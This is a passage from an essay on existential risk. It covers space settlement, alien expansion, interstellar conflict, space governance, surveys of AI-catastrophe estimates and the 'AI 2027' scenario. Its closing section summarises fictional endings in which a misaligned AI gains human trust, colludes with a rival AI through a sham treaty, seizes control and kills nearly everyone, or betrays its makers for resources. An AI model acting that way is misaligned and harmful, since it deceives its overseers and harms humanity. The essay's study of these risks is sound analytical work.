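where Δp is the increase in the chance of eventually settling space, p is that chance after the increase, and T is how long the settled future would last without the delay. If T is a billion years, Δp is 0.01 and p is close to 1, then d is 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the true figure could be higher. The number of lives lost per second doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes both delay and failure worse in the same proportion.

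The case for accepting delay to reduce existential risk depends heavily on how long the future lasts and on counting later lives as much as earlier ones. If people discounted future value by just 0.1% a year, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about ten years. The case also assumes that the future will be good on balance and that the delay will end.

Bostrom acknowledges that the comparison changes for people who give priority to those already alive. If nobody alive today would live to benefit from settlement, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which is terrible but comparable to other great tragedies. If people alive today have even a 1% chance of living to benefit, they have a strong interest in both safety and speed, as in his later work on when to launch superintelligence.

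### Other civilisations

Bostrom limited his calculation to one supercluster partly because aliens might reach more distant places first. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much room aliens would leave for humanity. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until other grabby civilisations displace them.

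The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Evolving intelligent life may require several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, the model's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, and some last about 2,000 times longer. Most civilisations should therefore appear far in the future, unless planets around long-lived stars are nearly all unsuitable.

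Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe. If so, a civilisation that sees an empty sky, as humans do, must have appeared before the aliens reached it.

The model has three unknowns. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of events in Earth's history. They estimate how often grabby civilisations begin by assuming that today is a typical time for one to begin. They estimate how fast these civilisations expand from the fact that astronomers don't see any. Slow expanders would be visible for a long time before they arrived, and should already fill large patches of the sky. But if a civilisation a billion light years away expanded at 80% of lightspeed, people here would first see it only 250 million years before it reached them, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby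 aliens expand at more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. Humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years, and each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Hanson and colleagues count about five times as many galaxies in a given volume as Armstrong and Sandberg. After adjusting for this difference, humanity's share would be less than 1% of the galaxies that probes travelling at 80% of lightspeed could reach in an empty universe. That share would still be enormous, but people who assume humanity could have billions of galaxies to itself may be overestimating the stakes by a factor of at least 100.

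The model also changes the estimate of how much would be lost if humanity went extinct. If aliens would settle any space that humanity left empty, they would almost certainly replace humanity eventually, whereas MacAskill gave aliens only about a 50% chance of settling this region.

Hanson and colleagues calculate that we can expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 can become "grabby", meaning that it expands rapidly through space. In that case, if humans face the same odds, they are very unlikely to spread across the universe.

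The evidence from the empty sky is weaker if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that conspicuous galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, but argues that machines could expand quietly and leave only faint traces. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which aliens could be expanding more slowly than the team estimates and astronomers might find long circular arcs at the borders of their territories.

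I put limited weight on the exact numbers, because the model depends heavily on treating the date humanity appeared as typical, and we have no direct observations of aliens to test it against. But there is a serious possibility that aliens will use the space, and Bostrom's calculation of wasted resources leaves it out.

### Could anyone take a galaxy away?

What happens when two civilisations meet depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Millidge (2025) imagined a war between equally advanced civilisations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, and concluded that a well-prepared defender would have a strong advantage. He is an AI researcher and stresses that he isn't a physicist.

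An attacker could combine the light of many stars into a laser beam, which would arrive without warning. But the attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could still hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not billions of small habitats that keep changing course at random.

Fast projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but defenders could see them coming. Defenders could make a projectile miss without destroying it, by blinding its sensors or pushing it slightly off course, which would take far less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would do even worse, because it would have to brake for thousands of years, which would reveal its position.

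If D is the distance in light years and v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of lightspeed, the longest possible warning in years is D × (1/v − 1). For a projectile at 90% of lightspeed, the defender's advantage shrinks quickly at shorter distances:

| Distance between the two sides | Age of a laser's aiming information when it hits | Longest warning of a projectile |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 20 seconds |
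| Neighbouring stars, 4 light years apart | 8 years | 5 months |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 11,000 years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

So Millidge's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to neighbouring star systems, and it applies even less to space near Earth today. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that current military technology gives attackers the advantage in space and makes conflict more likely.

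The anonymous *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* also disputes Millidge's physics, objecting that a laser fired from Andromeda would spread to millions of kilometres across, far wider than most targets. This seems right for the mirrors he describes, which are thousands of kilometres wide, and it makes the laser even less useful against scattered habitats. But if the beam carried the 10³⁵ watts he imagines and spread evenly to a width of six million kilometres, it would still deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about eight minutes.

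Defence could also require more resources than Millidge expects if the most efficient structures are too big to move out of the way of an attack. He accepts that a young civilisation would be vulnerable to a first strike, and that an attacker who hated the defenders might fight even if it lost more than it gained. A weapon that started a chain reaction, such as one that made stars explode, could completely change the balance between attack and defence.

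The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who discussed the essay in 2026, thinks a settled universe would probably end up divided stably among different owners. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. Whoever settled a galaxy first would probably keep it, so a race to settle galaxies lasting a few million years could largely determine how their resources were used for billions of years.

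MacAskill argued in his Forethought essay on lasting effects that if star systems are easy to defend, how people divide them will matter for as long as civilisation lasts. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. If bids followed today's distribution of wealth, the poorest half of the world's adults would get about 2% of the stars. Equal shares of the Milky Way would give each person alive about 30 stars.

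Distance would also make it very hard to agree on common rules later. Sending a question across the Milky Way and getting an answer would take 200,000 years, and distant groups of galaxies will eventually lose contact for good. One speaker in an 80,000 Hours interview suggests that people may want to decide what should be true for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or near the same planet.

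Rules built into the first probes could last without further contact. Armstrong and Sandberg propose using only two or three generations of probes, which would also mean less competition among settlers and less chance for values to drift than if settlers spread from star to star. The same method could spread a tyrant's rules just as well.

### The case against expansion

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement would make humanity less safe. Competition between states would extend into space, and colonies might become hostile powers. Some might allow dangerous research banned on Earth. Their inhabitants could evolve or redesign themselves until they no longer saw people on Earth as their own kind.

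He is particularly worried about weapons. Any technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, a risk of 0.02% per century. If the chance that someone would use the technology to cause an impact were higher than that, people would be safer without it.

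The problem is general, and Armstrong and Sandberg's launchers are an example of it. A one-kilogram probe at 99% of lightspeed carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Anyone able to send billions of these probes to other galaxies could also aim one at Earth.

Émile Torres goes further in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), arguing that settlers would spread out and become different species with different minds, religions and political systems. They would find it hard to trust or even understand one another, and no central government could keep order over such distances. Each group would have reason to fear a surprise attack and perhaps to strike first. Torres expects this to lead to catastrophic wars and suffering on an enormous scale, and concludes that people should welcome every delay in settlement.

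Defenders of expansion can reply that distance would protect settlers as well as divide them. A civilisation that is very hard to destroy has less reason to attack out of fear, even if it can't negotiate with its neighbours. This is a good answer for distant galaxies but a much weaker one for neighbouring stars. It barely answers Deudney, whose main concern is the solar system, where settlement would begin and a war would come with the least warning.

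A better reply to Torres is that restraint would work only if everyone kept to it forever. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that people might want to leave for religious reasons, to escape oppression or because they love space, and one successful group would be enough to begin settlement. Stopping everyone forever might take a world government with complete surveillance, which could become a permanent tyranny. If grabby aliens exist, staying home would also leave the space to them, and they might cause more or less suffering than humans would.

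These replies count against never expanding, but not against waiting. By Bostrom's own arithmetic, a pause of 1,000 years would lose only a millionth of a billion-year future. Even someone who wants as many happy people as possible should accept that loss if the pause was certain to end and made a good outcome as little as 0.0001 percentage points more likely. Bostrom and Torres disagree about whether a settled universe would be good, but both give people a reason not to rush. A pause would also give people time to find out how to prevent settlers from spreading slavery or torture, if they fear that could happen.

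### Governing claims before anyone can make them

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. It is less clear about what private companies may take. *Influencing United Nations Space Governance* notes that countries have to authorise and supervise their companies in space, but that international rules give those companies little guidance. Since 2015, American law has allowed citizens to own the resources they extract in space.

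MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) gives two reasons to settle these questions early. First, one country or company could use a temporary lead in technology to seize resources in the solar system, and then outgrow everyone else without attacking them. Second, decisions about ownership beyond the solar system would cover almost everything anyone will ever use.

He would like to postpone large-scale extraction and settlement. Governments could ban some uses of space, or require approval from several countries before anyone claimed resources. The rules could be written to take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had grown to 1% of Earth's. Countries that consider rapid expansion absurd would give up little by agreeing, since they would expect the rules never to apply.

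MacAskill also suggests that new space laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone can travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. An alternative clause would allow this travel only if inspectors could verify that it was for science. He thinks a clause like this might meet little resistance now. He would also make early agreements explicitly temporary, because nobody yet knows how best to use space.

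His shorter *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes establishing internationally that the existing treaty makes "seizers keepers" illegal. Researchers could also design a fair way to divide up space, in case that rule collapses once space becomes valuable enough. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* likewise recommends deciding ahead of time how to settle property disputes and restrict weapons, and argues that falling launch costs may make this an unusually good time to influence the rules.

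Some people doubt that a sudden grab for space is realistic. A reader's comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* compares anyone hoping to dominate the asteroid belt within a year to a medieval blacksmith hoping to build a modern factory. Developing the necessary technology faster would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. Radiation and the difficulty of sending power over such distances would also make permanent control by one group less likely. Superintelligence could speed up the research but couldn't remove these physical obstacles.

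If large projects are hard to hide, they should also be easier to regulate. A single fission probe of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe would carry more than four times as much energy as all the electricity the world uses in a year. Nobody could launch many of them without first building an enormous power supply in space, so inspectors could watch for solar swarms and giant launchers rather than for each small probe. But inspection would prevent a grab for space only if other countries could still stop the builder after detecting the project. An agreement would therefore have to come before any country or AI became too powerful for the rest to resist.

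## How likely the outcomes are judged to be, and what a long future requires

No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can work out the chance of one from past frequency, and every published figure is a judgement. The figures differ partly because people believe different things and partly because they answered different questions.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2023

For years the best-known estimate was Ord's in *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six. He judged AI the largest risk, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in 30. He put nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, and warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

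The 2022 forecasting tournament also covered AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that happened a 9.7% probability, and experts had given them 24.6%. This is some reason to distrust the lowest figures for AI risk, although a forecaster could be wrong about how fast AI improves and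 still be right that it won't kill everyone.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included several versions of a question about extinction risk. One version, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. Other participants were asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second median should have been lower than the first, but it was twice as high.

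### Statements and surveys from 2026

Some of the people closest to AI development became much more alarmed in late 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Overton (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*. Coxon gave no probability, though his statement is often mentioned alongside numerical forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

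In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure of about 50% for the chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says he thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether this happens. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will stay that way until it's too late to change course.

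In a series of lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a single person trying to stop the US military. He considers a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

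Larger groups have given lower figures. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributed about 30% of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

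In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel about 24 kinds of harm from AI. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel had 272 members, and a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. COVID-19 easily passed the first two thresholds, so a catastrophe by this definition can be far less severe than an existential one.

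| Who and when | Method | Horizon | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Personal judgement | About 100 years | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 1 in 6 |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | 2100 | AI causes human extinction | 3% and 0.38% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | 2100 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 12% and 2.1% |
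| AI researchers, 2023 | Survey, 1,321 answers | None given | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Existential risk and AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Survey before a summit, 59 answers | 2100 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | 2100 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
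| Saeri and colleagues, June 2026 | Expert panel | 2030 | Catastrophic harm from centralised power, despite practical countermeasures | Over 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Personal judgement | 10 years | AI kills all humans | Over 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Personal judgement | No end date | Everyone dies because of AI | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Personal judgement | 1 year | AI takeover | About 10% |
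| Christiano, November 2026 | Personal judgement | 3 years, at full speed | AI takeover | About 50% |

The tournament and the 2026 panel used almost the same definition of an AI catastrophe, so those two rows are unusually easy to compare. The experts' median was 12% in 2022 and between 2% and 10% in 2026, depending on the scenario. The 2026 figures suggest that in June 2026 most experts were less worried than Christiano or Irving. They don't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the two groups contained different people.

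The panelists might answer differently now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano partly bases his view on hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. Those results came after the panel had finished.

### Different events with similar names

"Everyone dies", "AI takeover" and "existential catastrophe" are different events, so a person with one set of beliefs can give each a different probability. For example, someone might expect an AI takeover in 20 of 100 possible futures, with everyone dying in half of those. In another eight futures, they expect a human dictator to use obedient AI to lock in a terrible regime. They therefore put the probability that AI kills everyone at 10% and the probability that AI takes over at 20%. If every takeover ruins the future,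 their probability of existential catastrophe is 28%. If the AI would build a good civilisation in five of the 20 takeovers, that probability falls to 23% under Greaves's definition.

Lists of experts' estimates that circulate online sometimes mix estimates of different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Christiano at 46%, between Yudkowsky at over 95% and LeCun at under 0.01%, while Longterm Wiki gives him 22%. Both numbers come from a post he wrote in 2023. He gave 22% as the chance of an AI takeover and 46% as the chance that humanity would, by any route, irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, half his estimate for takeover overall.

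Ryan Greenblatt is somewhat more hopeful about extinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average, but thinks the chance that it would cause literal extinction is about 25%. If the risk of takeover were 20%, the risk of extinction from takeover would be 5%.

Some definitions of existential catastrophe exclude most of what people fear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. An event that fell short of extinction counted only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This definition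 would exclude a takeover in which an AI ran an enormous economy and kept billions of people alive.

Writers use "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk, in different senses. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction caused by AI.

The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly a tenth of Christiano's annual figure. But Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying, and if half of takeovers killed everyone, Christiano's would imply about a 5% risk of that. Some estimates also assume that nobody slows AI down. Christiano hopes governments will, so his overall estimate for the next three years is below 50%.

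The estimates also depend on who answers. People who attend a summit on existential risk have mostly decided already that the risk is serious. The audience at the Harvard event gave a median of about 50% before it started, ten times the AI researchers' median on a similar question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got an answer of about 10%. The models learned from human writing that probably included discussion of the survey, so their answers add very little independent evidence.

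### Why informed people disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the steps of each argument into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired these across speakers, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. The two sides disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow, and rarely about current facts.

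The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, such as personal assistants that block manipulation by other AIs. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. The speed of improvement will become clear over time, but the only clear evidence about recovery might be a failure that nobody recovers from.

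The study covers only what guests said on one podcast, and Koçak and colleagues don't judge whose arguments are better. They found that values and definitions mattered much more in debates about AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as real human connection. Disputes about value drift are probably more like those debates, because two people could agree about every detail of life in the year 3000 and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

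### The missing estimates

Hardly anyone has estimated the probability of lock-in. Caplan's 2008 estimate of 5% for a lasting totalitarian world government is one of the few. The 2026 expert panel came closest with a question about democracy. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a disaster for many people, but it would be lock-in only if the new regimes were very hard to remove. The panel that considered centralised power looked only as far as 2030.

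No comparable survey seems to exist for value drift. Forecasters like questions that somebody can eventually settle, such as whether the population has fallen below 5,000, but there is no agreed way to check whether people's values have moved beyond anything their ancestors would have accepted after careful thought.

Researchers can consider these dangers important without attaching numbers to them. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. Those answers partly reflect how neglected each problem seemed, so they don't show which danger respondents considered more likely.

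MacAskill gives the broadest estimate in Forethought's essay on lasting effects. He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If possible futures are typically about 30 points from the average on a 100-point scale, the variance is about 900, and cutting it by a third to 600 reduces the typical distance to about 24 points. So even if MacAskill is right, most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

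His figure is an expected reduction in variance, not a probability of lock-in. A one-in-three chance that some event settles everything would reduce the expected variance by a third, but so would a certainty that several events each settle a little, adding up to a third. These two cases would call for quite different policies. The estimate mainly supports the view that this century could decide more than whether extinction or AI takeover happens.

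### How low the risk has to fall

If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have almost no chance of a long future. Let r be the risk in each century. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up all these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at one in six per century, humanity would get through an average of five full centuries before the one in which catastrophe occurred. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need to cut the risk to about one in 14,000 per century. For a billion years, it would need to cut the risk to about one in 14 million.

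In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this model to argue that high risk makes work to reduce it less valuable, or at best no more valuable, unless the danger will soon pass. Many people think instead that the higher the risk, the more important it is to reduce it.

Suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and can't affect later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If they survive, they get this century plus an expected (1 − r) ÷ r more, which comes to 1 ÷ r. The expected gain is therefore

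f × r × (1 ÷ r) = f

centuries' worth of value. Removing a tenth of the risk adds 0.1 centuries, or ten years, whether the risk is one in six or one in 6,000. At higher risk, the work is more likely to save humanity, but humanity then has less time left, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century.

Reducing existential risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable. Under Thorstad's formulas, cutting a one-in-six risk by a tenth is worth 0.6 times the value of the present century if value grows linearly, and about 109 times if it grows with the cube of time, as the volume of settled space might. He doubts that such fast growth will begin soon or continue for long.

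What makes the biggest difference is whether later risk falls. The idea that humanity faces a short dangerous period followed by a much safer one is called the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. If the risk is one in six this century and one in 100,000 in every later century, surviving this century is worth about 100,000 centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then adds

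0.1 × (1 ÷ 6) × 100,000 ≈ 1,667

centuries' worth of value, instead of 0.1. The gain shrinks if the dangerous period lasts longer or the later risk is higher:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,667 | 1,389 | 323 | 0.3 |

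Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend nearly everything on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

### What could bring the risk down

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect much lower risk and finds them all unconvincing. The first is that humanity will become wiser. A united world would care more about global dangers than separate countries do, but India and China each already contain about a sixth of the world's people, so uniting the world would give their governments only about six times as many people to care about. Thorstad considers even a 20-fold increase far too little. This argument seems weak, because caring 20 times as much could reduce risk by more than a factor of 20. For example, one well-enforced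 ban could remove nearly all the risk from a particular weapon.

The second reason is economic growth. In a 2020 model, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner showed that as people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from buying more. They should therefore spend more on safety, and risk could rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worries are technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay. Both are good objections, but growth might still help where safety technology is hard to misuse, such as better ventilation to protect against airborne diseases.

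The third reason is space settlement, which protects people mainly against natural disasters. Ord puts all natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, so removing it would hardly change his total estimate of one in six. Thorstad agrees that a base on Mars would help little against a superintelligence, and he expects safer, more distant settlements to take many thousands of years.

Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis can reply, much as the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has argued, that they don't need to be confident in it. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at one in six. Removing a tenth of this century's risk still adds nearly 17 centuries' worth of value in expectation, about 170 times as much as without the hypothesis. This reply is strong at 1% but becomes less persuasive as the probability gets smaller, because the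 calculation then depends on a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

One argument for reducing risk doesn't depend on the distant future. Gowers points out that cutting the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today could justify some of this work, but he disputes the claim that it has astronomical value.

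He mentions only in a footnote that AI might put civilisation under a single body able to manage existential risks, and says he can't address this in the space of a paper. Yet this may be the most important way for risk to fall. Superintelligence could design vaccines within hours or detect secret weapons programmes, and a single governing body could prevent wars between rivals. However, building superintelligence is also the largest source of risk in many of the estimates above.

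Suppose superintelligence carries a one-off 50% risk of destroying the future, and otherwise reduces later risk to one in 100,000 per century. Launching it gives an expected future of about 50,000 centuries. Without AI, Ord's total risk is about 7% per century, so never launching gives an expected future of only about 12 centuries. Waiting could still be better than launching now. If another century of work would cut the one-off risk to 10%, waiting would raise the chance of reaching safety from 50% to 83%, even after counting the other dangers in the meantime.

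A very low risk of extinction doesn't guarantee a good future either. If a singleton kept that risk at one in 100,000 per century, but had a one-in-1,000 chance each century of turning into a permanent tyranny, humanity would last about 100,000 centuries on average. Only about 990 of them would come before the tyranny, so about 99% of the future would be bad.

The result is very different if people can recover from tyranny. If each tyranny lasted 1,000 years on average, people would be free about 99% of the time. A long and good future therefore requires protection against extinction and some way to correct mistakes. These goals can conflict, since surveillance strong enough to stop every dangerous weapon could also stop every revolution. Value drift makes the problem harder because people have no reason to correct something they no longer see as a mistake.

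### The two endings of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, combines many of these dangers. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027. Its researchers find evidence that its best system is misaligned. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits into two versions, one for each choice.

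In the race ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs an even more capable successor, which wins the trust of politicians and gradually takes charge of the economy and the military. American and Chinese AI systems agree to a supposed peace treaty that serves their own goals. In 2030, after it has already taken over, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and goes on to settle space.

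In the slowdown ending, the committee switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and researchers eventually build an aligned superintelligence. China's AI is misaligned, but it agrees to betray its makers in return for resources in deep space. Poverty largely disappears, a world government forms under American leadership, and people begin to settle the solar system. But a handful of people control the superintelligence that made this possible.

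| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | No |
| AI takeover | Yes | No, although a misaligned AI gets a share of deep space |
| Gradual loss of control | Yes, at first, as people willingly hand over power | Possible, since AI does nearly all the work |
| Lock-in | Probably, of the AI's values | Quite possible, of a small group's power |
| Value of the future | Close to nothing, unless the AI's civilisation is worth having | Anywhere from dismal to excellent |

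The race ending is an existential catastrophe on almost any view, though on Greaves's definition that depends on what the AI creates. The closest things to people in its future are engineered creatures that approve of everything the AI does, which gives little reason to expect that future to be valuable. The slowdown ending looks like a success to someone who fears only misaligned AI. On MacAskill's view, it could still be worth only a small fraction of the best possible future, and under a cruel or closed-minded committee it could become what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation. The co-authors say they don't recommend this path and that it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

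They have changed their forecasts several times since. Kokotajlo's own median date for AI that could do everything people can had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. In December 2025 the group released a new model whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the previous model's. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2195, and his co-author Eli Lifland gave the same chance for 2028 to 2165. In April, after faster progress than they had expected, both moved their dates for automated coding roughly a year and a half earlier. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027, if nobody slows down, is close to the scenario's original schedule.
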